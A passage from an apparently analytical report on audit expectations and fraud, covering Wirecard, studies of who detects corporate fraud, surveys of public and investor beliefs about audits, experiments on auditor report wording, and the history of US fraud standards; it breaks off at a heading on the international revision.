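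By the time of the 2019 audit, the money had supposedly moved to two banks in the Philippines. When EY checked with them, both banks said that Wirecard was not a customer and that the documents in their names were forged. On 18 June 2020 Wirecard announced that EY could not find enough evidence of €1.9 billion in cash, about a quarter of the group's balance sheet. Four days later it admitted that the money probably did not exist, and on 25 June it filed for insolvency.

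Journalists at the *Financial Times* had been questioning Wirecard's accounts since 2015. After the newspaper published more detailed allegations in 2019, Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG, a rival audit firm, to investigate. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not establish whether the revenue from the partners between 2016 and 2018 was real. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, had meanwhile taken Wirecard's side. In 2019 it banned investors for two months from betting against the shares and filed a criminal complaint against two of the journalists.

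Munich prosecutors later charged Wirecard's chief executive, Markus Braun, and two other former managers with fraud, alleging that the business with the partners was invented. Their trial began in December 2022, and Braun denied the charges. In a separate case, a Munich court declared Wirecard's 2017 and 2018 accounts void. In April 2023 APAS, Germany's audit regulator, found that EY had breached its professional duties in the audits for 2016 to 2018. It fined the firm €500,000, fined five individual auditors, and barred the firm for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other public-interest companies.

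EY said in 2020 that Wirecard was an elaborate fraud involving people in several countries, and that even very thorough audit work may not uncover such a scheme. Both the forgery and the breaches of duty seem to have been real. A careful auditor might believe a forged letter from a trustee, but would not have needed to depend on the trustee. The fraud was exposed once EY got answers from the banks, so Wirecard is poor evidence that auditors are helpless against forgery.

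### Who finds fraud

In ACFE's 2026 report, external auditors were the first to detect 2% of fraud cases. Tips accounted for 43%, and more than half of those came from employees. Internal auditors followed with 15% and reviews by managers with 13%. A lack of audits does not explain the 2% figure, because 83% of the organisations had an external audit of their accounts.

But most of these frauds were too small to concern an external auditor. Half cost the victim $104,000 or less. In 90% of cases somebody stole or misused the organisation's property, while only 6% involved false financial statements, at a median cost of $1 million. If Tarn's storeman appeared in ACFE's files, that would not mean Pell & Croft had failed. The frauds that external auditors found tended to be much larger, with a median loss of over $300,000.

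False financial statements are more worrying because the median case lasted 24 months, long enough for auditors to have reported on at least one set of false accounts if the company was audited. ACFE does not say how many of these companies received clean opinions. Its members submitted the cases voluntarily, and ACFE says the cases do not represent all fraud worldwide.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009), later published in the *Journal of Finance*, is a better source on frauds the size of Wirecard. It starts with 2,171 lawsuits that shareholders brought against American companies between 1996 and 2004. Limiting these to domestic companies with more than $750 million in assets leaves 501. The paper then excludes suits that courts dismissed, suits that settled for less than $3 million, and other doubtful or irrelevant cases, which leaves 216 alleged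 frauds, including Enron and WorldCom.

For each fraud, the researchers read about 800 news articles to identify who first exposed it. This was often not the person who became famous for it. Sherron Watkins, for example, is widely known as the Enron whistleblower, but the researchers credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*. They coded every case twice, a year apart. As a check, they looked at share prices, which fell an average of 20% in the two days around the date they had picked.

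Auditors exposed 10% of the frauds. Employees exposed 17%, the media 13% and industry regulators 13%. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, exposed 7%. These shares depend on how the cases are coded, since a 2007 version of the study by Dyck and colleagues put the auditors' share at 14%.

Even 10% may understate what auditors did. If auditors qualified their opinion and an analyst then worked out why, the analyst could get the credit. An audit of the accounts would also be unlikely to reveal many of the cases. About a third involved a company concealing some other kind of lawbreaking. The auction house Sotheby's, for instance, had not told shareholders that part of its revenue came from fixing prices with its rival Christie's.

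Dyck and colleagues offer two reasons why auditors are not better at exposing fraud. Employees often come across the evidence in their ordinary work, while outsiders have to look for it. Auditors also gain little by exposing fraud. Those who did were more likely to lose the client than those who did not, and the researchers found no significant evidence that they gained new clients to make up for it.

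The auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% after October 2002, when a new American standard widened their responsibilities for fraud. The standard may have helped, but Enron and WorldCom had just collapsed, and Congress had tightened the law on audits. Auditors had also seen Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, go out of business, which gave them another reason to be more careful.

### How much fraud stays hidden

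Any list of exposed frauds leaves out the ones that nobody exposed. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used Andersen's collapse to estimate how many there were. About a fifth of large listed American companies were Andersen clients in 2001. After the Enron scandal, these companies had to find new auditors, who had good reason to examine their books closely. Journalists and investors were also suspicious of the companies. The researchers compared the frauds that then came to light at former Andersen clients with those that came to light elsewhere, counting only frauds that had begun before the extra scrutiny started at the end of November 2001.

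Suppose frauds came to light at 3% of the former Andersen clients and 1% of other companies. If both groups committed fraud equally often, and the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former Andersen clients, then the true rate was 3% in both groups, and only one in three frauds at the other companies came to light.

The actual estimate was also about one in three, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. Depending on the measure, the estimated chance of detection was 29% for frauds that auditors had helped to reveal, 34% for corrections to published accounts that went beyond clerical errors, 47% for securities fraud in general and 52% for cases in which the SEC took action over accounting or auditing. The researchers concluded that about 10% of large listed American companies were committing securities fraud in an average year. On these figures, fraud would come to light at about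 three companies in every hundred and stay hidden at about seven.

If Andersen's clients were already more dishonest than other companies, the method would overstate how common hidden fraud was. The researchers compared the two groups for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign of this. Auditors had caught frauds at 1.9% of Andersen's clients and 2.0% of other companies, and statistical scores that predict manipulation from a company's accounts were no worse for Andersen's clients. Andersen's clients did include about twice the proportion of utility companies and carried more debt. The researchers adjusted for these differences, but nobody can directly check how much fraud stayed hidden in those years.

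Other likely errors have the opposite effect and would put the true detection rate in normal times below a third. The new auditors and the journalists surely missed some frauds at the former Andersen clients, and after Enron people probably looked harder at other companies too. The researchers therefore present their figure for undetected fraud as a minimum.

This result weakens the claim that inherent limitations explain most missed fraud. When people had a strong reason to look, they found roughly three times as much fraud, which means that much of what they had missed before was detectable. But the new auditors were not the only people looking, and the study does not estimate what the same scrutiny of every company would cost. It also covers only large American companies around the turn of the century, and much of the law has changed since then.

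### Frauds that never enter the figures

All these studies count frauds that happened and were made public or investigated. An audit may do most of its good before a fraud reaches that stage. Tarn's sales director might drop his plan when he hears that Pell & Croft write to customers. Or the auditors might question an odd-looking order, and Tarn's finance director might remove it before publishing the accounts. Shareholders would then receive correct accounts and a clean opinion without learning what had happened. An auditor who gives up a client because the managers seem dishonest may also stop a fraud without leaving any public record.

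ACFE's comparison of fraud victims with and without an external audit does not settle how much an audit reduces fraud losses. The median loss was $100,000 at organisations that had an audit and $150,000 at those that did not. But all 18 safeguards that ACFE examined were associated with lower losses, and a written code of conduct was associated with a larger reduction than an audit was. The code itself is unlikely to halve fraud losses. Organisations that write one are probably better run in other ways, and the same may be true of those that pay for an audit. The comparison also covers only organisations that had suffered a fraud, so it leaves out any where an audit deterred the fraudster.

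The law requires every listed company to have an auditor, so researchers cannot measure how much audits deter fraud by comparing audited listed companies with unaudited ones.

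## What surveys show the public and investors believe

Nobody can count the frauds that audits prevent, so people judge auditors by what they see, such as news of companies that collapsed soon after a clean opinion. The main evidence on how the public understands audits is the survey behind ACCA's 2019 report. A survey company questioned 11,000 people, 1,000 in each of Australia, Canada, the Czech Republic, Greece, Malaysia, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Singapore, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Men and women were equally represented, and respondents varied in age, education and household income.

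### Four descriptions of an auditor

ACCA asked people which of four descriptions of an auditor's work best reflected their views. The differences between them are small:

| The auditor... | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| gives an opinion on whether the accounts give a true and fair view and contain no material mistakes from fraud or error | Nothing |
| verifies that the accounts contain no material mistakes from fraud or error | "Verifies" is too strong |
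| verifies that the accounts contain no mistakes from fraud or error | "Verifies" is too strong, and "material" is missing |
| verifies the accuracy of the accounts | The same two faults, and no mention of fraud |

Overall, 34% picked the correct description. The share was 48% in Greece and 25% in the UK, and the correct description was the most popular choice in only four of the 11 countries.

The British score is what random guessing would produce on a question with four options. If everyone who didn't know the answer had guessed at random, the overall score of 34% would mean that only about 12% knew it, since a quarter of the other 88% would have been right by luck. The true share was probably higher, between 12% and 34%, because people who misunderstand audits are drawn to the wrong descriptions and so are right by luck less often.

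Some of the wrong answers are worse than others. Someone who chose the second description knows that auditors look for fraud as well as error, and only for mistakes big enough to matter. In everyday English it is natural to say that Pell & Croft "verified" Tarn's accounts. Someone who chose the fourth may think that a clean opinion rules out the storeman's thefts. Both count as equally ignorant in the 34% figure. The question also asked for people's views, so a respondent who thinks auditors ought to verify the accounts could have chosen "verifies" while knowing that they don't.

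Only the Greeks and the Czechs could answer in translation, and their countries have the highest shares of correct answers in ACCA's chart, while Britain has the lowest. An audit expert translated the Greek version. Greeks may understand auditing better than the British do, but the translations may also have made the right answer easier to spot among such similar choices.

People also struggled to say what an auditor's report contains. No more than half of the respondents chose any one item on the list, which included the opinion itself, and many answered "don't know". ACCA suggests that the public rarely reads these reports, which is surely right. But the question refers to a "PIE audit report", and few people outside the profession know that a PIE is a public interest entity, such as a listed company or a bank.

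### Company failure

ACCA also asked whether people agreed that "If auditors did their job as they should, we wouldn't have company failures," and 55% did. Agreement reached 75% in Malaysia, where there had been recent corporate failures, while most people in Canada and New Zealand disagreed. In the UK, 48% agreed, according to City AM's *The public still doesn’t understand audit*.

ACCA's report describes the 55% as people who believe that following existing auditing standards would prevent company failure. But the question does not mention standards, and it leaves respondents to decide what an auditor's job should be. A shareholder who knows the present rules and thinks auditors should do much more to protect companies could agree with it. City AM instead reported that nearly half the British public thought auditors should be responsible for stopping failures. Only the belief ACCA describes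 is a mistake about what audits do now.

The format probably raised the figure as well. People tend to agree with statements in surveys, and a fairer test would have shown half the sample the opposite statement. The only alternative to yes or no was "neither agree nor disagree", and the survey asked anyone who chose it to explain why, which would discourage people in a hurry. The 93% who answered yes or no are therefore weaker evidence of strong views than ACCA takes them to be.

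Even allowing generously for all this, a large minority of the public seems to be wrong about what an audit can do, since Tarn could lose its customers to a cheaper rival and go bankrupt after a faultless audit.

When asked explicitly about the future, 70% said that audit should evolve to prevent company failures, and this was the most popular answer in every country. The extra work people most wanted was on a company's solvency, liquidity and viability, meaning its ability to pay its debts and stay in business. Only 34% would accept a small increase in audit fees, and 31% a small increase in the time an audit takes. In four countries, the most popular answer was that audits should take less time. ACCA acknowledges that not everyone who wants a wider audit is willing to accept the consequences.

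### Fraud, and the word "expect"

On fraud, people chose the statement that best matched their expectations of auditors, and 35% chose the strictest option, that auditors should always detect and report any fraud. The other options included the present duty, to detect and report material fraud while recognising that inherent limitations sometimes make this impossible, and a stricter duty to always detect any fraud that affects the accounts.

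Each of these three options began with "I expect auditors to", which can express either a prediction or a demand. ACCA reads it as a demand and counts the 35% as evidence that people want more from auditors. Some of those respondents may have meant that auditors already catch every fraud, a mistake that belongs in the knowledge gap under ACCA's own scheme. The survey can't distinguish them from the respondents who were demanding more.

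### Do people who know more ask for less?

ACCA then compared people's answers on fraud with their answers about the auditor's role. Among those who had picked the correct description of the role, 46% chose the present duty on fraud, compared with 18% of those who thought that auditors verify the accuracy of the accounts. ACCA concludes that narrowing the knowledge gap would lead to better decisions about new duties, and asks policymakers to keep the link in mind. It accepts that many other things shape opinion and calls for more research.

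The comparison does not show that knowledge causes people to ask for less, though the link may well exist. Someone who has worked in an accounts department is more likely both to know the auditor's role and to sympathise with auditors, and ACCA reports no adjustment for education or occupation. The wording of the options could also produce a link. The correct description of the role and the present duty on fraud are both the long, careful options containing "material" or "materially", so a patient reader who prefers qualified statements would tend to choose both. A respondent who believes that auditors should check everything would choose the sweeping answer both times, so the two questions would measure one attitude.

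Even if the link is causal, and a campaign to teach people what auditors do led the whole public to answer as the knowledgeable group did, 54% would still not choose the present duty. A few of them would have no opinion or want auditors to have no duty on fraud, but most would presumably still want auditors to do more.

Interviews for the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), also count against the idea that understanding brings acceptance. For the FRC's *Improving Confidence in the Value of Audit*, the polling firm YouGov interviewed 36 people for an hour each, including politicians, fund managers, finance directors, journalists, academics and auditors. They spoke of a rule making companies change audit firm regularly as if it were still a proposal, so the interviews probably took place before the European Union introduced one in 2016.

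All 36 interviewees had a good understanding of the legal remit of an audit, but they disagreed about whether it was enough. Those closest to the work, such as finance directors and audit firms, had the most confidence in audits. Journalists and academics had the least, and wanted a redesigned audit that would protect the public from failing institutions. Thirty-six interviews can't show how common each view is, but they do show that people who understand what an auditor does can still want much more.

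ACCA is a professional body, so it may be biased, though the bias could go either way. If the gap is mostly due to ignorance, its members have less to change. But wider audits would bring them more work, and ACCA prominently published the public's demands for such audits.

### American institutional investors

Professional investors ought to know more about audits than the general public. The Center for Audit Quality, which calls itself the voice of the American public company audit profession, regularly surveys people at banks, pension funds, insurers and similar firms. For its *Annual Institutional Investor Survey* (2026), published in March, the research company KRC questioned 300 of them online in November 2025. Respondents needed more than five years' experience, a post at director level or above at a firm managing at least $500 million, and a close interest in audit matters. This excluded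 investors who never look at the auditor's report, who are probably the most likely to misunderstand it.

Of the 300 investors, 91% trusted the accuracy of audited accounts either completely or a great deal. The figure was 90% in the previous survey, which the Center for Audit Quality (2025) carried out with 309 investors in November 2024. Most accounts deserve a good deal of confidence, even if about one large American company in ten commits securities fraud in an average year, as Dyck and colleagues estimate. But 38% of the investors in the newer survey trusted audited accounts "completely", which is more than reasonable assurance can support.

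The Center for Audit Quality concludes that investors have realistic expectations and do not look to audited information for guarantees about a company's future. However, it did not ask investors what an audit guarantees. Its supporting figures mainly show that investors often read quarterly reports and use them to track performance, which people with quite unrealistic ideas about auditors could also do.

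The survey's questions on fraud come closer to testing a belief. Investors ranked seven groups by their responsibility for preventing and detecting company fraud. Auditing standards give the main responsibility to a company's managers and board, yet fewer than 30% of investors ranked either of these first. External auditors were the first choice of 17%, slightly more than chose company management. Another large group chose internal audit teams, which is nearly right because those teams work for the company.

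The ranking is weak evidence, however. If people had ranked the seven groups at random, 43% would have put external auditors in their top three, and 48% did. Another ranking in the same survey looks even more like chance. Investors chose the three most trustworthy of nine sources of information, and each source was chosen by between 27% and 38% of them, when random choice would have given 33%. "Independent audit by an audit firm" came eighth, behind earnings releases and earnings calls, which a company's own managers produce. Either these investors had no settled preferences or many of them answered carelessly.

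In its *Institutional Investor Survey Q1 2025* (2025), the Center for Audit Quality asked 100 investors whom they held most responsible when a listed company publishes fraudulent accounts. Senior management came first with 41%, followed by the board or its audit committee with 25%, and only 12% named the external auditors. Of the same investors, 79% rated the level of fraud at American listed companies as medium or high. They do not seem to believe that a clean opinion means there is no fraud, though the survey did not include that question.

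The Center for Audit Quality, a trade body for auditors, has an interest in reporting that investors trust audits and blame managers for fraud. But it publishes all its survey questions and answers, including the finding that 35% of investors were very or extremely concerned about audit firms' independence from the companies they audit.

### The Audit Trust Index

The Centre for Public Interest Audit sponsors a similar annual survey in the UK, the Audit Trust Index. According to the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW, 2024), the Centre's members include audit firms and two professional accountancy bodies. ICAEW is one of those bodies and provided the Centre's first funding.

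The Centre for Public Interest Audit's *Announcing the Second Instalment of the Audit Trust Index* (2025) reports a Censuswide survey of 105 finance directors, 100 equity investors and 73 chairs of audit committees, the board committees that oversee the audit. All 278 were satisfied with how auditors conduct audits. In each group, between 97% and 99% were satisfied with how auditors respond to the risk of fraud.

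City AM's *Confidence in audit quality surges despite knowledge gaps* gives 2024 satisfaction figures of 86% for finance directors, 77% for investors and 94% for audit committee chairs. The previous survey, fifteen months earlier, had very different results. Board Agenda reported that the share of chairs who doubted that auditors could spot financial distress fell from 32% to 4% over the same period. ICAEW's *Trust in audit on the rise* (2025) suggests that new quality standards and better inspection results may explain the rise. But fifteen months is a short time for auditors to win over so many people, and a change in who answered seems at least as likely an explanation, especially for the chairs, since only 35 of them took part in 2024.

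The Centre for Public Interest Audit's *2026 Audit Trust Index* (2026) found 96% satisfaction, including people who were only "somewhat" satisfied. Satisfaction was 91% on the narrower question of whether an audit gives worthwhile assurance that accounts are true and fair.

Two of the three groups, the finance directors and the audit committee chairs, are in effect the auditors' clients. Tarn's finance director and audit committee chair could both be delighted with Pell & Croft while the sales director's invented orders remained undiscovered in the accounts. The index also mostly measures satisfaction with the service rather than understanding of it, and people can be satisfied because they think it covers more than it does.

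The 2025 results show some sign of this. City AM reported that many respondents had only a partial or limited understanding of what auditors are responsible for. Beale, the Centre's executive director, wrote that understanding of auditors' duties on fraud "remains uneven" and that the expectation gap still needed bridging. So almost everyone approved of how auditors were handling fraud, including some people who were unsure what auditors had to do about it. For the problem of false assurance, approval from people who were unsure matters more than the 100% figure.

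The sponsor has an interest in that headline. When the results came out, the British government had promised a law to create a stronger audit regulator but had not introduced it. The Centre for Public Interest Audit was arguing for "proportionate" reform, and a finding of universal satisfaction supports the case against drastic change.

### Surveys of the public since 2019

No independent survey from 2023 to 2026 appears to have measured what the general public believes about audits. Recent academic questionnaires, such as those in Morocco and Ghana, went to a few hundred people at most, largely auditors, accountants, managers and bankers. Edelman DxI (2025), in partnership with a chartered accountants' organisation, surveyed 1,725 people in ten markets, but all were financial decision-makers at director level or above, and the survey was about trust in accountants.

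The best figures on the public are therefore seven years old and come from a professional body. They predate the collapse of Wirecard, which may have changed how much people trust a clean audit opinion, at least in Germany, though the survey did not cover that country.

### Who believes what

The best-documented misconception is that a proper audit would keep a company from failing, and the evidence that people believe this concerns the general public. The 55% figure is probably too high, and the belief is weaker in Canada and New Zealand than in Malaysia. Many people also think that auditors verify the accounts, though some of them may be using "verify" loosely. The public clearly wants auditors to do more about fraud than the standards require, but it is unknown how many people think auditors already do.

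American institutional investors seem to know that managers commit fraud and deserve most of the blame for it. Their most likely error is overconfidence in the figures, since 38% trust audited accounts completely. In the UK, some finance directors, investors and audit committee chairs admit that they do not fully understand auditors' responsibilities, but the published results do not show what they get wrong. The journalists and academics the FRC interviewed should not be counted among those who misunderstand the audit, because they understood it and thought it inadequate.

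Nobody has measured what private shareholders, the people with savings in a few companies like Tarn, think the auditor's report assures them of. ACCA did not report their answers separately from those of people who own no shares, and the surveys of professionals exclude them. These shareholders may be relying on the report when they invest their own money, without an analyst to interpret it.

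## Whether explaining the audit in the auditor's report corrects readers

The auditor's report is an obvious place to correct private shareholders who misread a clean opinion, because they have it in front of them. Since 1988 standard-setters have required auditors to add text about what managers are responsible for, what auditors do and what an audit cannot promise. Researchers have tested this text on bankers, analysts, shareholders and students. Readers tend to find reports with this text clearer, but it has done much less to change what they believe about auditors' duties.

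### From two paragraphs to several pages

According to Kusaila's *Communicating the expectations gap*, American auditors have used standard wording since 1934. For nearly forty years before 1988, their usual report had only two paragraphs and did not mention reasonable assurance, materiality or the managers' responsibility for the accounts. Fess and Ziegler reported in 1977 that only a third of the individual shareholders and fewer than half of the bankers and analysts they surveyed completely understood it. The Cohen Commission and a later American commission on fraudulent reporting both judged the report inadequate.

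In 1988 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which then set the American standards, replaced its standard auditor's report with a three-paragraph version under *Statement on Auditing Standards No. 58* (SAS 58). Auditors now had to state that the accounts were management's responsibility, that they had sought reasonable assurance against material misstatement, and that they had examined evidence "on a test basis". An earlier draft also mentioned intentional misstatement (fraud), but the AICPA dropped the reference. *On The Effectiveness Of The Auditing Standards Board In Improving Audit Communication* (Gist, Shastri and colleagues, 2005) suggests that the AICPA may have done this because auditors and readers would have understood the term differently.

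International standard-setters adopted a similar report, and later versions of ISA 700 made it longer. The revision that took effect in 2016 introduced the detailed account of auditors' work that Pell & Croft may now move to an appendix. In the United States, the PCAOB approved a new report in June 2017, after almost a decade of work. It added section titles, a fuller description of auditors' responsibilities and, for listed companies, the phrase "whether due to error or fraud".

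In the old American form and the present international one, Pell & Croft's report on Tarn would run roughly as follows:

| Subject | Short form, before 1988 | Long form, now |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | Nothing | Tarn's managers prepare the accounts and run the controls that keep them accurate. We audit the accounts. |
| The work | We followed professional standards and made the tests we thought necessary. | We worked out where the accounts might be materially wrong, through fraud or error, and designed our tests to match. |
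| The limits | Nothing | Our assurance is high, but it is no guarantee that we found every material misstatement. Fraud is harder to find than error, because people may collude, forge documents or override controls. |
| The conclusion | In our opinion, the accounts fairly present Tarn's finances under the accounting rules. | In our opinion, the accounts give a true and fair view of Tarn's finances under the accounting rules. |

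### Readers find the longer report clearer

In 1989, Kelly and Mohrweis published one of the first tests of SAS 58, comparing how bankers and investors saw the old report and the new one. According to Gist and colleagues, both groups found the new report easier to understand. The bankers thought auditors were taking on less responsibility than before. If they had previously expected too much, this is the correction the AICPA wanted, but the study included no auditors to compare them with. The investors, who probably needed correcting more, thought auditors were taking on as much responsibility as before.

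Gist and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 1991 with 123 bank officers and financial analysts and 122 auditors, mostly in Oklahoma. Everyone read a short description of an invented paint manufacturer and one of three audit reports on it. The first was the old two-paragraph report and the second was the SAS 58 report. The third was a version of the SAS 58 report in which the auditors also gave their opinion that the accounts were free of material misstatement due to fraud. Participants then marked how far they agreed with 14 statements on a seven-point scale, and the researchers combined the answers into three average scores:

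| Average score out of 7 | Old report | SAS 58 report | SAS 58 report with fraud wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity, according to bankers and analysts | 4.44 | 4.88 | 5.09 |
| Clarity, according to auditors | 4.69 | 5.30 | 4.63 |
| Auditors' legal risk, according to bankers and analysts | 3.86 | 3.80 | 4.30 |
| Auditors' legal risk, according to auditors | 4.18 | 3.94 | 5.41 |
| Need for more information, according to bankers and analysts | 5.15 | 5.23 | 4.90 |

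Gist and colleagues conclude that the AICPA served readers well, and that the fraud wording would not have improved the report because auditors and readers judged it so differently. The clarity scores are weaker support for this than they seem, because they measure only whether people thought they understood the report. A shareholder who takes a clean opinion as proof that nobody is stealing from the company could strongly agree that the message was "completely understandable". The bankers and analysts also wanted just as much extra information after reading the SAS 58 report as after reading the old one.

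The fraud wording is also a poor test of stating auditors' duties more clearly, because it came close to a promise. Auditors had good reason to think it riskier than the other two versions.

### Whether it changes their beliefs

A better test is to ask people what auditors are responsible for and compare their answers with auditors' answers. Most of these studies give people pairs of opposite statements, such as "the auditor is responsible for detecting all fraud" and "the auditor is not responsible for detecting all fraud", and have them mark a point between the two.

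In 1991 Hatherly, Innes and Brown tested an expanded auditor's report with British MBA students. According to Quick's summary, the longer text changed what the students thought, but it also raised their expectations about matters it did not mention. This is a halo effect, in which a good impression of one thing spreads to others. Someone who reads a full and careful account of how Pell & Croft planned their tests might conclude that Tarn is well run. The researchers warned that this effect might even widen the expectation gap.

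A 1997 study by the same three researchers included auditors as well as MBA students and used 18 pairs of phrases. This time the expanded report narrowed the gap and opened no new ones, although it moved the students' views further from the auditors' on some points. The halo effect is therefore a real possibility, but it does not occur regularly.

In 1994 Monroe and Woodliff asked Australian auditors, accountants, directors, creditors, shareholders and students about a new wording of the auditor's report in Australia. They used 48 pairs of phrases about the responsibilities of auditors and managers, the reliability of the accounts and the company's prospects. The new wording removed some of the differences between auditors and the other groups and created others. Part of this mixed result may be due to chance. If the researchers used the usual 5% threshold, two or three of 48 comparisons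 between two groups would be expected to appear statistically significant even if the groups agreed on everything.

Two studies from 2001 are more favourable. Manson and Zaman questioned auditors, finance directors, analysts and bankers in the UK and found that the longer report brought their views closer together on the subjects it covered. Leung and Chau found the same among bankers and auditors in Hong Kong, but thought the expectation gap might grow in the long run.

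In *The ISA 700 Auditor's Report and the Audit Expectation Gap*, Gold, Gronewold and Pott (2012) gave German auditors and users of accounts a summary of a company's accounts with either the full ISA 700 report, which explains the audit, or the opinion alone. Auditors and users broadly agreed about how reliable the accounts were and what managers were responsible for, but disagreed about the auditor's responsibilities. The gap was no smaller among people who had read the explanations. Gold and colleagues suggest that users may need only the opinion. It may be enough for judging the accounts, but the remaining disagreement shows that users do not learn from it what auditors do.

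A more recent experiment tested decisions instead of beliefs. In *The impact of changes to auditors' reporting and audit committee strength* (2023), Höfmann, Pott and Quick described an invented listed company to 85 German bank directors. All the directors read that the company could repay a bond only with help from its parent company. Some received an audit report with a section on the responsibilities of managers and auditors, and others received one without it. Separately, the researchers varied whether the auditors drew attention to the doubt about the company's survival.

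The researchers expected directors to become more cautious when reminded that managers prepare the accounts. But the section on responsibilities did not significantly change how far directors relied on the accounts or how willing they were to lend to the company, invest in it or recommend its shares. The auditors' warning about the bond did make their decisions less favourable, although the directors already knew about the problem.

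The result on responsibilities does not rule out a small effect. The experiment compared only 44 directors who saw the section with 41 who did not. Groups of that size give about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 standard deviations, which would be a large effect for a few paragraphs of standard text.

The studies that compare readers with auditors measure how far readers' answers are from auditors' answers, so they treat auditors as correct. If new wording also changes the auditors' answers, the gap can shrink or grow without anyone understanding audits better.

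### Why the text may not work

Explaining the audit in the report may fail to correct readers simply because few people read it. Accounting Today's *Auditor Reports Frequently Misunderstood* describes focus groups of finance chiefs, bankers, analysts, private investors and auditors, which showed that people often misread auditors' reports or do not read them. Kusaila notes from earlier research that most people who look at the report check only that the opinion is clean, though some also look for the audit firm's name. *Perceptions of unqualified statutory audit reports* (2021) found that auditors, financial advisers and bank lending officers in Malta rated the opinion by far the most important section of the revised report.

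A banker in a hurry can sensibly skip the explanation of the audit after reading it once. Pell & Croft would put almost the same text in their report on a healthy rival of Tarn, so rereading it teaches the banker nothing about Tarn. But the investors and analysts who first pressed for a better report wanted auditors to help them through complicated accounts and point out the most subjective parts, according to the IAASB's 2012 *Invitation to Comment*. Standard-setters later met some of this demand with key audit matters. In *The effect of disclosing key audit matters and accounting standard precision* (Coram and Wang, 2020), which tested non-professional readers, key audit matters did not narrow the expectation gap by themselves.

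But when the text did not correct participants in the experiments, failure to read it cannot be the full explanation, because the researchers handed them the report and asked them to read it. The text probably had more effect there than it has in ordinary life.

In *All I Want to Know is, Can I Get on the Plane?*, Ariel-Rohr, Brazel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 25 experienced business professionals, who thought that people generally did not understand the auditor's report, possibly because its wording was too complicated. They wanted a simpler report that told them more about the audit process, but most worried that proposed additions, such as disclosures about fraud, could do harm.

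Simpler words might not be enough, however. Asare and Wright (2012) asked auditors, bankers and non-professional investors to interpret the standard American report. Users and auditors disagreed about its broad messages, such as who was responsible for what and what the auditors had concluded. Disagreement over technical terms did not explain this. If Tarn's shareholders believe that an auditor's job is to catch thieves, a better definition of "material" is unlikely to change their minds, because they may read the explanation in light of that belief.

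Readers may also discount the disclaimers as self-protection, because the auditors who choose to emphasise that fraud is hard to find are the people whom shareholders would sue for missing it. In a 2004 American study by Specht and Sandlin, auditors themselves were sceptical that a statement renouncing responsibility for fraud would narrow the gap. But the evidence for the self-protection explanation is thinner than for the others, because the experiments mostly measured what people believed and not why they ignored the text.

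### The case for keeping it

Explanations in the report still have some value. Manson and Zaman's study, and Leung and Chau's, suggest that people can learn a specific point when the text deals with it directly. The explanation costs little to print, and shareholders have a right to find out what an audit involves without buying a textbook. In Gold and colleagues' study, participants broadly agreed about what managers were responsible for, whether or not they had read the explanations. Decades of similar wording in reports may have helped to teach them that, though they could also have learned it elsewhere.

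The text also records what auditors have agreed to do. If Tarn's bank sued Pell & Croft over the sales director's invented orders, the firm could point to its statement that its assurance was not a guarantee. This would not excuse careless work, but it would make it harder for the bank to argue that the auditors had promised to find every fraud. The auditors in Gist and colleagues' experiment clearly thought wording affected their legal risk, since they gave the fraud version a much higher score.

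The people who decide such cases can misunderstand audits too. Quick's review includes American studies from 1991, 1994 and 2001 in which judges or jurors saw the auditor's role very differently from how auditors saw it. In the 2001 study, jurors and auditors disagreed even about who was responsible for the accounts, although auditors had been stating this in their reports for more than a decade.

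A disclaimer's legal value does not depend on whether shareholders understand it, so auditors and standard-setters could be satisfied with one that corrects hardly anyone. The presence of a disclaimer may therefore be poor evidence that readers know the limits of the auditor's work.

The studies likewise support using disclaimers on other kinds of report to correct a particular misunderstanding, but not relying on them to lower readers' confidence to the right level. Höfmann and colleagues' result suggests that a warning may work better when it is about the specific company and bears on a decision the reader has to make. The comparison with disclaimers is imperfect because the bond was bad news about the company, whereas a disclaimer describes the limits of the auditors' work.

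Standard-setters could also test new wording before requiring it. They could ask a few hundred shareholders to read Pell & Croft's report on Tarn and say whether the storeman might still have stolen £30,000 worth of gears. They would learn much less by asking whether the shareholders found the report clear.

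## How standard-setters have changed auditors' duties on fraud

Besides explaining the audit better in the auditor's report, standard-setters have changed the audit itself, revising its fraud requirements about once a decade since the 1970s. Most of these revisions added steps, but the aim of those steps, reasonable assurance against material fraud, has hardly changed since 1988.

### The American standards from 1977 to 2002

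In 1977 the AICPA told auditors to plan their work to search for material errors and "irregularities", its word for fraud. A year later the Cohen Commission went further, saying that auditors had a duty to look for fraud and that the public could expect them to find any that ordinary professional skill and care would uncover. It also wanted managers to publish a statement accepting responsibility for the accounts.

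The AICPA took ten years to act on the advice about auditors. *Statement on Auditing Standards No. 53* (SAS 53) came out in 1988 as one of nine standards that accountants called the expectation gap standards. Another of the nine, SAS 58, lengthened the auditor's report. Under SAS 53, auditors had to design the audit to give reasonable assurance of detecting material irregularities, a stronger duty than searching for them. Earlier guidance had let auditors rely on managers' honesty unless something suggested otherwise, but SAS 53 required them to assume neither honesty nor dishonesty.

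In 1997, SAS 82 finally used the word "fraud". It required auditors to assess the risk of fraud separately in every audit, and listed warning signs such as managers whose pay depends on hitting a profit target. SAS 99 followed in October 2002, after Enron and WorldCom. It required the audit team to discuss how somebody could falsify the accounts. Auditors also ordinarily had to presume that the sales figure was at risk of fraud, and always had to test whether managers had overridden the company's controls. At Tarn, the presumption would direct Pell & Croft to the sales figure, where the sales director hid his invented orders.

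Both later standards kept SAS 53's aim and added procedures. Dyck and colleagues found that auditors exposed a larger share of frauds after SAS 99, though not necessarily because of it.

In April 2003 the PCAOB, which Congress had created the year before, temporarily adopted the AICPA's standards for audits of listed companies. Its current fraud standard, AS 2401, is based on the AICPA's SAS 99. The AICPA still sets the standards for audits of private companies, so the United States has two fraud standards.

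### The international revision

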